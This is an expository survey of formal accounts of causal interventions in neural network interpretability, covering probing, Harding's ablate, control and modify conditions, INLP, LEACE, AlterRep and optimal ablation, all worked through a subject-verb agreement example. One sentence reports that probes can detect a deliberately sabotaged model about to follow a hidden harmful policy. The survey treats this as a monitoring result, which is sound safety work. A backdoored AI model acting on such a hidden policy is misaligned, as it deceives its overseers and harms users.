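# Formal frameworks for defining and comparing causal interventions on neural networks

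## What an intervention on a neural network is and what it depends on

In research on how neural networks work internally, an intervention is a change that a researcher makes to one of a network's internal values while the network runs, to see how this affects the output. If the output changes, the value made a difference to it. It is harder to tell which information in the value was responsible, because a single value can carry several kinds of information at once and a crude change disturbs all of them. Several formal accounts of what makes an intervention a proper one address this difficulty, and they differ on some important points.

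A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. It computes the output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Training sets the network's weights, which are the numbers it multiplies by, and these stay the same for every input. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the input.

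Most current language models are transformers, whose parts *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Each word or word fragment has its own list of numbers, the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. At every layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, a block of neurons transforms what is already at the position, and both add their results to the stream. An activation can therefore be one number (for a neuron) or a long vector (for the residual stream at some layer). A component here is the part the researcher chooses to change. It can be a neuron, a head, a layer, or a subspace, meaning one or more directions in the space of activation vectors. Subspaces take more work to find than neurons. A researcher can go through neurons one at a time, but finding a direction that spans several neurons requires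 an extra tool, such as a trained classifier (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*).

A component h of a neural network has an activation h(x) on input x. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, splits the network at h into an upstream part, which produces h(x), and a downstream part g, which turns h(x) into the output. The whole network is then f(x) = g(h(x)). This is exact when h is an entire layer. When h is a single neuron, the downstream part also needs values that bypass h, so f(x) = g(h(x), x). An intervention replaces h(x) with another value h̃ and lets everything else run as usual, which gives g(h̃, x). Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as do(h := h̃), in the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causation. In practice, the researcher's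 code pauses the run at h, overwrites the stored numbers and lets the run continue. The weights don't change, and the next run is normal.

### The agreement example, and why a probe is not enough

Subject-verb agreement is a recurring task in this literature. For example, BERT, a language model that fills gaps in text, has to supply the verb in "The man with the children ___ at us". Harding notes that it gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", which is correct because the verb agrees with "man", even though "children" is closer. A natural hypothesis is that some activation in BERT encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and that BERT uses this activation to choose the verb form.

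The property Z in this example is the subject's number. An intervention on it should leave a second property, the number of "children", unchanged. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) make this division in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, based on the fact that in English only the subject's number determines the number of the verb. Harding uses the same sentence a little differently, targeting the number of both nouns and protecting the grammatical structure. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the test to newer models from the LLaMA and Pythia families.

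The older way to look for the subject's number is to train a probe. A researcher runs the network on many sentences where the subject's number is known, stores h(x) for each, and trains a small classifier to predict the number from h(x). If the classifier does well on sentences outside its training set, h(x) carries information about number, but the downstream part of the network may not depend on that information.

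*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a unit can encode information without affecting the output. Its example is a small network that adds three digits, i, j and k. The three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and multiplies the other two by zero. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, but overwriting that unit with 9, or any other number, leaves the output at 6.

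Training can also produce idle parts like those designed into that network. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which a probe recovered a property with high accuracy although the task did not require it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested how a property influences behaviour, rather than whether it can be extracted, by removing what a probe had found. As *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) restates the result, a probe's performance need not track how much the property matters to the task. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention among the reasons that information can be left over from earlier processing and that a probe may have detected something that merely tends to accompany the property.

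Probes are still useful when the goal is only detection. Barez and colleagues describe simple probes that detect when a deliberately sabotaged model is about to follow its hidden harmful policy, with a score above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. But showing that a model chooses "waves" *because* it has registered a singular subject requires changing the activation and observing the effect on the verb. Mueller and colleagues date the first recent experiments of this kind to 2017 and 2018, and their wider spread to 2020.

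### What the measured effect depends on

Let D be the input distribution, that is, the inputs with their probabilities, and let m be a number computed from the output. The effect of an intervention is then the average, over inputs x drawn from D, of

m(f(x)) − m(g(h̃, x)).

Mueller and colleagues call this difference, for a single input, the indirect effect, and Barez and colleagues use the same expression for activation patching. The formula includes the component, the inputs, the replacement value and the output measure, but not the property Z. Z enters only through the researcher's reasons for choosing a particular h̃ and their interpretation of the result. Much of the formal accounts is devoted to connecting Z more closely to the experiment.

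The measured effect depends on the replacement value, even in the adding network. With the input (1, 2, 3) and the output itself as m, overwriting the middle unit with zero gives an effect of 6. Using the unit's average over all digits, 13.5, gives −7.5, and using its value from the input (4, 5, 6), which is 15, gives −9. All three are correct measurements of the same unit on the same input. In the agreement example, the corresponding replacements are zeros, an average activation, or the activation from "The men with the children ___ at us" (an interchange intervention), and the researcher has to decide which of them bears on the hypothesis.

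The choice of component can also mislead, because an intervention that has no effect does not prove that the component is unused. If overwriting h leaves the verb unchanged, h may be unused, but Barez and colleagues warn that the network may also hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same answer by another route.

Suppose next that D contains only sentences in which the subject and the nearby noun have the same grammatical number. A component that tracks the subject's number and one that tracks the last noun's number will then behave identically, and no intervention with values drawn from those sentences can distinguish them. To guard against a version of this problem, Canby and colleagues discard sentences until the two nouns' numbers are statistically independent, then train the probes they use to evaluate their interventions.

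Harding describes how an experiment can appear to succeed even though the edit changed more than the intended property. A researcher edits an activation to erase information about grammatical number, predicts that BERT will then assign "wave" and "waves" about equal probability, and observes this result. The researcher doesn't notice that the edit has also scrambled information about the sentence's grammatical structure. Losing the information about which noun is the subject would produce the same even split, so the result no longer supports the claim about number.

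Whether an intervention appears to have an effect depends on how the output is measured. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) scores agreement by the probability of the wrong verb form divided by the summed probability of both forms. If an intervention moves BERT from 99% "waves" and 1% "wave" to 60% and 40%, this score rises from 0.01 to 0.40, but accuracy doesn't change because the right form is still more probable. A measure can also overstate an effect. A referee of Harding's paper imagined an intervention that moves a model from 99% "is" and 1% "are" to 99% "was" and 1% "were". A measure that tracked only the probability of "is" would show a large effect, even though the model's grasp of number is intact.

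Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, were early in building this relativity into a definition. They studied image classifiers, and in their scheme nobody can ask how influential a neuron is without naming a quantity of interest and a distribution of interest. The influence of neuron j is the average, over the distribution, of the partial derivative of the quantity with respect to that neuron's activation:

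influence of j = average over x from D of ∂g/∂hⱼ, taken at h(x).

A derivative measures the effect of a very small change, so this measure is closely related to overwriting but can give a different result when the change is large. It explains one classification if D is a single picture, and picks out what the network generally relies on for cats if D is all pictures of cats. The quantity can be the score for "sports car", or that score minus the score for "convertible". When Leino and colleagues used the difference, the most influential unit responded to the region of the car's hard top, which distinguishes the two classes.

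They also compared influence with the cruder practice of looking for highly active neurons. For a given class, they kept a selection of the 4,096 neurons in one layer, set the others to zero, and counted how many pictures of the class the network still recognised. The full network recognised 14% of chainsaw pictures, compared with 71% when it kept only neurons chosen by influence and 21% when it kept only neurons chosen by activation level. There were no false positives in any of these cases. As in the adding network, neurons in this trained classifier can be highly active and still contribute little.

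The papers use the letters *D* and *Z* for other things. Harding uses *D* for a task, which consists of a finite set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. Geiger and colleagues use *D* for the vectors that encode the inputs, and Barez and colleagues use it for a decoder in a separate tool. Leino and colleagues use *Z* for the whole space of activations, while Mueller and colleagues use a lowercase *z* for the component. Joshi and colleagues use *h* only for activations after a change of coordinates and *a* for the raw activations.

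### Measuring uncertainty and distance

Researchers usually measure how far an intervention changed what an activation encodes by comparing a probe's predictions before and after the intervention. These predictions are probabilities, and researchers mostly use three measures to compare them. Let P and Q be two distributions over the values z of a property.

- Entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z), measures how uncertain a single distribution is. An even split between singular and plural has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. A split of 99% to 1% has 0.08 bits.
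- Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log₂ (P(z)/Q(z)), measures how badly Q serves as a stand-in for P. It is zero when the two are equal and has no upper limit.
- Total variation distance, TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose that before an intervention, a probe is 99% confident that the subject is singular. The table shows the three measures for different outcomes, where P is the prediction before the intervention and Q is the prediction after it.

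| Prediction after (singular, plural) | Entropy after, in bits | KL(P‖Q), in bits | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 0.01, 0.99 | 0.08 | 6.50 | 0.98 |

Entropy is the same in the top and bottom rows, although the probe's answer is reversed in the bottom row. Entropy can therefore show whether information has been lost, but not whether it has changed. KL divergence detects the reversal, but its value depends on the order of its arguments. For the middle row, KL(Q‖P) is 2.33 bits and KL(P‖Q) is 0.92 bits. Harding defines the loss of information by entropy and the preservation of other properties by divergence. Canby and colleagues use total variation distance throughout because its fixed range lets them measure interventions that erase a property and interventions that change its value on the same scale.

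### Five accounts of a proper intervention

Harding defines an intervention by the property it changes, as do Canby and colleagues: it should change what the activation encodes about the subject's number but not what it encodes about "children". Work on ablation defines an intervention by the component it disables, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, look for the constant replacement value that best simulates the network without that component. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction, which compares the network with a simpler causal model and requires matching interventions on the two to have matching effects. In causal scrubbing, the researcher swaps in activations from inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent, and keeps the hypothesis if the network's behaviour stays the same. Joshi and colleagues start from the claim and ask the researcher to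 state the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question, before choosing an intervention.

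## Defining an intervention by the property it changes

Researchers often claim informally that a network represents some property of its input. Suppose a version of BERT trained to judge grammaticality rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that BERT has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this suggestion, the researcher first has to decide what would make it true. Harding takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science for when a component h represents a property Z:

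- Information: the activations of h, taken over all the inputs of a task, carry information about Z.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation on some input to represent Z wrongly.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Harding includes the third because people want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes, and an incorrect representation explains the "waltzes" error.

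The information criterion needs no intervention. The mutual information between Z and h is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), the number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than H(Z|h), so H(Z) minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about grammatical number. Harding counts the criterion as met when a successful probe exists.

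Mutual information is defined over the whole set of activations, but an intervention changes one activation at a time. Harding therefore measures the information in a single activation relative to a probe, as the negative entropy of the probe's prediction. This measures the probe's confidence, regardless of whether the prediction is correct.

### Probes as stand-ins for the rest of the network

The use criterion involves the counterfactual claim that the output would be worse if h(x) carried less information about Z but were otherwise unchanged. The reduction must be in the information available to the downstream part of the network. Researchers know every multiplication that this part performs, but no single step corresponds to reading the subject's number, because the network processes many properties at once.

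Harding's solution is to use probes as proxies. Each successful probe is one way of decoding the property from the activation. If an edit reduces the information for every probe that is a plausible proxy, it should also reduce it for the network, whichever way the network decodes it. Two constraints limit which probes count:

- The linearity constraint admits only probes of the form softmax(Wh), where W is a matrix and softmax turns its outputs into probabilities.
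- The size constraint excludes a probe if a strictly smaller one from the same family does at least as well. Size means the rank of the matrix for linear probes and the width of the hidden layers for small neural networks.

Better evidence about a particular network can override both. The linearity constraint clearly makes sense when the downstream part is linear. For other networks, it rests on experimental evidence that they often decode properties linearly anyway. Harding also excludes probes that could succeed by memorising. A standard check is to assign random labels to words and test whether a probe of the same design can learn them.

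Researchers also use probes to decide where to intervene. Simple probes often succeed only in a run of middle layers, and Harding suggests looking for representations there. A low-rank linear probe may be good for this purpose even if the network decodes the property nonlinearly.

No one can test every plausible probe, but Harding replies that a researcher can train several and treat them as a sample, much as cross-validation uses a few ways of splitting a dataset to draw conclusions about all of them. Extra probes take little compute because they need no further runs of the network. Harding also recommends training probes with random parts of the activation set to zero, which makes them more likely to find every place that holds the information. Both methods work within a family of probes, but no number of linear probes gives evidence about information that is read nonlinearly.

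Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends small linear probes by comparing them to a child on a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult can too, but the child's failure does not show that the adult would fail. Similarly, a simple probe's success is evidence that information is available to the network. Its failure after an edit is only weak evidence that the edit removed the information, because the network may still be able to use it.

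### The ablate, control and modify conditions

Let h be the original activation and h̃ the edited one. Let p_Z(h) be the distribution over values of Z that a probe predicts from h, and let Y be any other property. Harding's conditions have to hold for every successful probe that counts as a plausible proxy:

- Ablate condition for Z: H(p_Z(h̃)) > H(p_Z(h)).
- Control condition for Y: KL(p_Y(h) ‖ p_Y(h̃)) ≈ 0.
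- Modify condition for Z and a target distribution t: KL(t ‖ p_Z(h̃)) < KL(t ‖ p_Z(h)).

The first makes the probes less certain about Z, the second keeps their predictions about Y nearly the same, and the third moves their predictions about Z towards a chosen answer. Harding combines them into three interventions.

| Intervention | Effect on Z | Effect on all other properties | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
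| Ablate | meets the ablate condition | meets the control condition | use: the output should get worse |
| Modify | meets the modify condition for t | meets the control condition | an explanation: the output should change as it predicts |
| Correct | meets the modify condition for the true value of Z | meets the control condition | misrepresentation: the output should improve |

An ablate intervention, in this sense, removes a property, whereas ablation more commonly means disabling a whole component. A modify intervention changes a property's value.

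Suppose a probe gives a 95% probability that the subject of "The man with the children ___ at us" is singular, and an edit lowers this to 60%. The prediction goes from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.6, 0.4) and its entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits, so the ablate condition holds for this probe. If the target is "certainly plural", or t = (0, 1), the divergence from the target is −log₂ of the probability of "plural". That probability rises from 0.05 to 0.4, so the divergence falls from 4.32 to 1.32 bits, and the same edit also meets the modify condition towards the plural.

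The overlap occurs for every property with two values. Entropy rises exactly when the prediction moves closer to an even split, and any such move raises the probability of the label to which the probe had assigned the lower probability. But an edit can meet the modify condition without raising entropy. For example, an edit that takes the prediction to (0.01, 0.99) meets the condition but lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits. With three values, a prediction can become less certain while one unlikely label loses probability, as in a change from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.39, 0.01).

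For a property such as number, Harding's conditions do not distinguish edits that remove information about the property from edits that change its value. BERT should give "wave" and "waves" similar probabilities if the activation contains no information about number, but should prefer "wave" if the activation encodes a plural subject. Both of Harding's conditions require only a change in the right direction, however small, while Canby and colleagues' completeness score measures how far the edit goes.

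Harding sees an advantage in such weak requirements, because a small edit is more likely to leave other properties alone. The control condition is the hard one to meet, because an ablate intervention has to satisfy it for all other properties, and no one can list them all. Harding replies that researchers have to choose which confounders to check whatever method they use to test counterfactuals about networks, and that probes make it easy to check many. The list should include any property that features in a plausible explanation of the network's behaviour. For properties not on the list, the researcher can choose the smallest edit that makes the intended change, and can compare its side effects with those of random edits of the same size.

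Correlated properties remain a problem. A researcher can look for inputs that have one property without the other. Harding accepts that if two properties always occur together in the training data, it may be indeterminate which of them the component represents.

### Output that changes "in an expected way"

To show use, Harding requires the output to degrade "in an expected way", not merely to get worse. The change must plausibly relate to Z and reflect what the edit was meant to do. The shift from "is" to "was" that Harding's referee imagined fails this test.

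The clause also requires the researcher to work out which inputs should be affected. Erasing the subject's number should not change BERT's prediction for "The man with the children waved at ___", because the missing word does not depend on whether the subject is singular or plural. If the prediction gets worse, Harding takes this as evidence that the edit disturbed some other property. Such sentences test the control condition without a probe, and can reveal damage to properties that nobody thought to probe for. But Harding gives no formula for what is expected, so the strictness of the test depends on what the researcher predicts beforehand.

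Researchers would naturally test for use on inputs that the network handles correctly, and for misrepresentation on inputs that it gets wrong. In the "waltzes" case, the researcher applies a correct intervention that moves the probes towards "noun". If the activation had misrepresented the word, BERT should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

### Whether a representation belongs to one task

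Harding's criteria apply to a component performing a particular task, so the same component might represent number in one task and not in another. Harding stipulates the task to avoid a dispute among philosophers about whether the internal states of language models have any meaning independent of human interpretation. If they do, researchers still need to find out which properties the states represent, and if they don't, researchers still need a principled way to find and manipulate whatever makes representational explanations useful.

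Yetman considers the two accounts complementary but objects that defining representation relative to a task, as Harding does, makes explanations less general. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not only how they make one trip. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. None of these conditions mentions a specific task. However, Yetman accepts that whether behaviour counts as robust depends partly on the task and the environment, so this account is still partly relative to the task. A researcher can move from Harding's kind of claim towards Yetman's by repeating the intervention on several tasks.

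Yetman leaves out misrepresentation because success and failure also depend on how the system uses the representation. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who only uses highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else. The first case points to a weakness in the correct intervention. If later layers misuse what an activation encodes, correcting the activation may not improve the output, and the test will then miss a misrepresentation. Harding partly allows for this by saying that incorrect representations typically, but not always, make performance worse.

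### Swapping in an activation from another input

The simplest method Harding assesses is the interchange intervention, such as the swap between the sentences about "the man" and "the men". If the two inputs differ only in Z, the swap appears to guarantee a modify intervention towards the plural.

Such pairs are easy to build for simple sentences but hard to find for many properties. Harding also raises the more basic problem that the method controls what is true of the inputs, not what the activations encode. The second activation may misrepresent the subject's number, or may encode the rest of the sentence differently from the first. To explain an error, we need to know what would have happened if the component had represented this input correctly. The swap shows what would have happened if the component had been in the state it was in for another input. The two results can differ, particularly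 in networks that treat similar inputs differently for no apparent reason.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) edits the activation directly, using what linear probes have learned. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced it to remove information such as gender from vectors that stand for words. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the activations. For a property with two values, the classifier amounts to one direction w.
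2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along w. The result lies in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which the classifier gives a score of zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations. It often still beats guessing, because several directions can each carry part of the information.
4. Repeat until no new classifier does better than guessing, then apply all the projections together as a single matrix.

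Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on a widely used set of word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network trained on the same edited vectors still reached 85.0%.

Harding regards INLP as an approximation of the ablate intervention, with two shortcomings. INLP considers only linear probes, so it fails the ablate condition if some plausible proxies are nonlinear, as they may be given the 85.0%. It can also fail the control condition. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), the probe for the subject's number uses only the first value, and the probe for the number of "children" computes 0.6 times the first value plus 0.8 times the second. The second probe's score is 2.0, which the logistic function turns into an 88% probability of "plural". To erase the subject's number, INLP sets the first value to zero.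 This lowers the second probe's score to 0.8 and its probability to 69%, although the intervention was not meant to change what the activation encodes about "children".

This happens whenever two probes use directions that are not at right angles. A space with d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more properties than dimensions, some must interfere. Harding adds that INLP is stronger than necessary, since it makes the probe's prediction uniform although the ablate condition requires only some increase in entropy, but still considers it useful for coarse-grained evidence of use.

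### Linear guardedness and LEACE

Linear guardedness is a stricter standard for erasing a property from activations. It requires that no linear predictor, even one trained after the edit, can predict the property from the activations with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds for every convex loss if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property.

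One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average output for singular subjects equals its output on their average activation. The same holds for plural subjects, so if the two average activations are equal, the predictor's average output is the same for both. With a convex loss, replacing the varying outputs with their average cannot increase the expected loss, so a constant guess is at least as good.

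An equivalent condition is that no coordinate of the activation has any covariance with the property. Many edits achieve this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average, among edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a shift. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where μ is the average activation, W rescales the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P projects onto the directions that covary with the property after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

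For example, an activation might have two values with averages of zero, variances of 2 and 1, and a covariance of 1, where the subject's number affects only the average of the first value. Setting the first value to zero guards the property and produces a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the first value with its best linear estimate from the second, which in this case equals the second value. This also guards the property, but the mean squared change is 1 because the edit keeps the part of the first value that the second predicts.

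However, guardedness concerns averages, so it does not guarantee that each activation meets Harding's ablate condition. In this example, LEACE changes (1, 3) to (3, 3), and the confidence of a cruder probe that uses only the first value rises from 73% to 95%.

LEACE also does much less damage than INLP. In *LEACE*'s experiments on removing part-of-speech information from BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and classifiers could still predict part of speech better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses this information. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. Because INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, its effect is difficult to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information.

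*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing the direction between the two groups' averages with a single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also changed words' nearest neighbours less.

Side effects can inflate the measured effect of an intervention. Using LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B at once raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. SAL, a similar method that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24, while random erasures of the same rank left it at 0.69. The model evidently relies on this information, but SAL alone would have exaggerated how much.

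The guarantee covers only linear predictors. Consider activations in a plane, with singular subjects in the upper right and lower left quadrants and plural subjects in the other two. If the clusters are balanced, both averages are at the centre, and no linear predictor can distinguish singular from plural. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) points out that a classifier with four classes can still identify the quadrant, and therefore the number. Such a classifier only applies a linear map and chooses the highest score, much like the last step of a language model that picks the next word. The paper also proves that a classifier with two classes cannot reveal the number in this way, under assumptions that include rounding its probabilities to two values.

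Correlated properties cause a problem even for linear readers. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study image data, but their argument carries over to the agreement example. Suppose that plural subjects tend to occur with plural nearby nouns, and that an edit removes every linear trace of the subject's number, even among sentences whose nearby nouns have the same number. The average activation can then depend only on the nearby noun. Call the two averages m₁ for plural nouns and m₀ for singular ones. Across all sentences, the averages for plural and singular subjects differ by

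β(m₁ − m₀),

where β is the probability of a plural noun given a plural subject minus its probability given a singular subject. Guardedness across all sentences requires this difference to be zero. Since β is not zero, m₁ must equal m₀, and the edit has also erased every linear trace of the nearby noun's number. Otherwise, the subject's number remains linearly readable within at least one group of sentences.

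Here, complete erasure conflicts with Harding's control condition, and no choice of linear eraser can resolve the conflict. He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, using four image models, and found that attributes remained detectable within groups for all four. They also note that guardedness holds on the data used to fit the eraser but not necessarily on new data. For agreement, a researcher can avoid the conflict by balancing the sentences so that β is zero, as Canby and colleagues do for their evaluation probes.

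### AlterRep

AlterRep uses the directions that INLP finds, but changes the encoded value instead of erasing it. It splits an activation into the part h_N that INLP would keep and a part along each direction w. If every w has length 1 and points towards the value "yes", the edited activations are

h₊ = h_N + α Σ |w·h| w and h₋ = h_N − α Σ |w·h| w.

Every classifier that INLP trained outputs "yes" for h₊ and "no" for h₋, whatever it output before the intervention. With α = 1, the intervention reflects any direction with the wrong sign, and a larger α exaggerates the result.

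Harding mentions AlterRep as an approximation of the modify intervention for properties with two values. It has the same side effects as INLP and can make them larger. In the earlier example, AlterRep with α = 1 changes (2, 1) into (−2, 1), and the probability that "children" is plural falls from 88% to 40%. With α = 4, the probability falls to 2%.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* used α = 4 and eight directions to change whether BERT encoded a missing verb as inside or outside a relative clause. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the verb is outside the clause and should agree with "skater". Encoding it as inside should make BERT more likely to choose "are", to agree with "officers". The directions were trained on sentences with only past-tense verbs, so the verbs did not show number agreement.

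In the 12-layer version of BERT, encoding the verb as inside the clause raised the probability of an error by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Encoding it as outside lowered the probability by at most 2 points overall, because BERT was already right in most cases, but by up to 16 points on sentences that BERT had got wrong. This last edit is an attempted correct intervention by Harding's definition, and the improvement suggests that BERT's errors came partly from misrepresenting where the clause ended.

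The effect was also expected in Harding's sense. It did not appear in sentences where the clause boundary should make no difference, and edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Probes could detect clause boundaries at every layer, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. The absence of an effect in the other layers is weaker evidence, because later nonlinear layers may use the information in a form that linear directions do not capture.

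### Gradient-based edits

A gradient-based edit starts from a trained probe and adjusts the activation until the probe gives the desired answer. The probe's weights stay fixed. At each step, the researcher computes how the probe's loss L, relative to a target t, would change with each coordinate of the activation, and moves the activation a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

h ← h − η ∇L(t, p_Z(h)),

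where η is the step size. The probe can be nonlinear, as long as it has a gradient.

Harding notes that researchers have approximated a correct intervention by using the property's true value as the target, though with only one probe. Other targets would give other modify interventions, and a target split evenly between the property's values could satisfy the ablate condition. Harding knew of no work that had tried such a target. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a similar method for removing protected attributes, which repeatedly moves each activation towards a nonlinear probe's decision boundary between two values. Unlike INLP, this method doesn't reduce the number of dimensions the activations occupy.

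Nothing in the basic method protects other properties. Harding proposes adding a penalty for each one, so that the edit minimises

L(t, p_Z(h̃)) + Σ λ_Y L(p_Y(h), p_Y(h̃)),

where the sum runs over the other properties Y that the researcher has probes for, and λ_Y sets how much each matters. This builds the control condition into the edit itself. In the two-number example, an unpenalised edit moves (2, 1) straight along the first axis, perhaps to (−2, 1), and disturbs the reading for "children". Moving to (−2, 4) instead reverses the subject's number just as much and keeps the score for "children" at exactly 2.0. If both probes used the same direction, no such alternative would exist, and every gain on one property would come at the expense of the other.

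## Defining an intervention by the component it disables

The edits described so far all require a property and a probe for it, but ablation requires neither. To measure how much a network depends on an attention head, a researcher can disable the head and see how much worse the network performs, without knowing what the head encodes. But the head always adds some vector to the residual stream, and later layers take the result as input, so the researcher has to decide which vector counts as the head being absent.

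Li and Janson start from what they take ablation to be for, which is to find the best performance the network could have reached on the inputs in D without the component. "Without the component" means that the replacement value carries no information about the current input. Performance is the loss relative to the intact network's own predictions. The resulting measure of importance is the ablation loss gap,

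Δ = average over x from D of L(g(h̃, x), f(x)).

For language models, L is the KL divergence, so Δ is zero if the ablation changes nothing. Many researchers instead measure the loss against the correct answers. A component that makes the network worse on D then has a negative Δ, and an ablated network can appear to outperform the full one.

### Kinds of ablation

The table gives the replacement value for each common kind of ablation. Here x is the current input, x′ is another input from D, and π(x) is a version of x that lacks the information needed for the task.

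| Ablation | Replacement value h̃ | Total or partial |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | total |
| Mean | average of h(x′) over D | total |
| Resample | h(x′), with x′ drawn independently of x | total |
| Noise | h(x) + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution | partial |
| Counterfactual | h(π(x)) | partial |
| Counterfactual mean | average of h(π(x′)) over D | total |

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of x, and partial if it can depend on x. Resample ablation is total even though it inserts a real activation full of information, because the information concerns a different input. (Causal scrubbing also relies on resampling, for reasons that come later.)

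Noise ablation adds noise to the original activation without removing it. If a network's output equals the component's activation h(x), adding noise with variance σ² produces a mean squared error of σ². The researcher's choice of σ then determines the result, whatever information the component carries.

Counterfactual ablation is an interchange intervention that replaces a component's activation on an input x with h(π(x)), its activation on a neutral input π(x). Since π(x) usually differs from x by only a few words, the replacement is largely consistent with the model's other activations on x. But because of the shared words, h(π(x)) also contains some information about x. Researchers have to design π separately for each task, and many tasks have no obvious neutral input.

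Even mean ablation can leak information. Researchers usually compute a separate average for each position in the text. If only one sentence in D has a twentieth word, the average at that position is that sentence's own activation, so the ablation removes nothing there. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the later positions.

### Deletion, spoofing and the best constant

Replacing an activation can do damage in two ways. It can remove information about x that the network would have used (deletion), or it can insert misleading information (spoofing).

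Suppose that only h carries information about whether the subject is singular, and that the network assigns probability 1 to "waves" in "The man with the children ___ at us". If h is replaced with a value that carries no information, and the network then assigns probability 1/2 to each of "wave" and "waves", the KL divergence from its original prediction is 1 bit. If the replacement comes from a sentence about "the men", the network assigns probability 1 to "wave" and the divergence is infinite. Both replacements delete the same information, but the second also makes the network respond to x as if it were another input.

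Spoofing can also give later layers inconsistent information. If h̃ encodes a plural subject while other components still encode a singular one, later layers receive a combination that may never have occurred in training, and this alone can make their output poor. Whether such unnatural activations invalidate an experiment is a separate dispute.

Li and Janson want to measure deletion and keep spoofing to a minimum. Their optimal ablation replaces h(x) with the constant

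a* = the value of a that minimises G(a), where G(a) = average over x from D of L(g(a, x), f(x)).

No total ablation has a smaller loss gap than optimal ablation. Let A be the replacement value used by any total ablation. A may be random, but it is independent of x, so fixing A = a doesn't change the distribution of x, and the loss gap given A = a is G(a). The ablation's loss gap is therefore the average of G(A) over the distribution of A. Since a* minimizes G, this average is at least G(a*), the loss gap of optimal ablation.

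The proof requires A and x to be independent. A partial ablation can have a smaller gap, and the trivial one that leaves h(x) unchanged has a gap of zero.

The argument for using the smallest gap is that if two replacements both carry no information about x, the missing information can't explain why one does more damage. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess over the optimal gap to spoofing. This seems right, but the optimal gap can itself include some spoofing, because every possible value of h may carry a specific meaning for the later layers. Li and Janson accept that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of importance is the correct one.

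There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson approximate it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The mean is optimal when the output is linear in h, the coefficients multiplying h do not depend on h, and the loss is squared error. For other networks, the mean can be arbitrarily bad.

An alternative is to train the network so that a zero activation means "no information". Dropout does this by setting random activations to zero during training. But retraining produces a different network from the one under study, and dropout favors networks that spread the same computation over many components, which makes each component harder to interpret.

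### A component with two values

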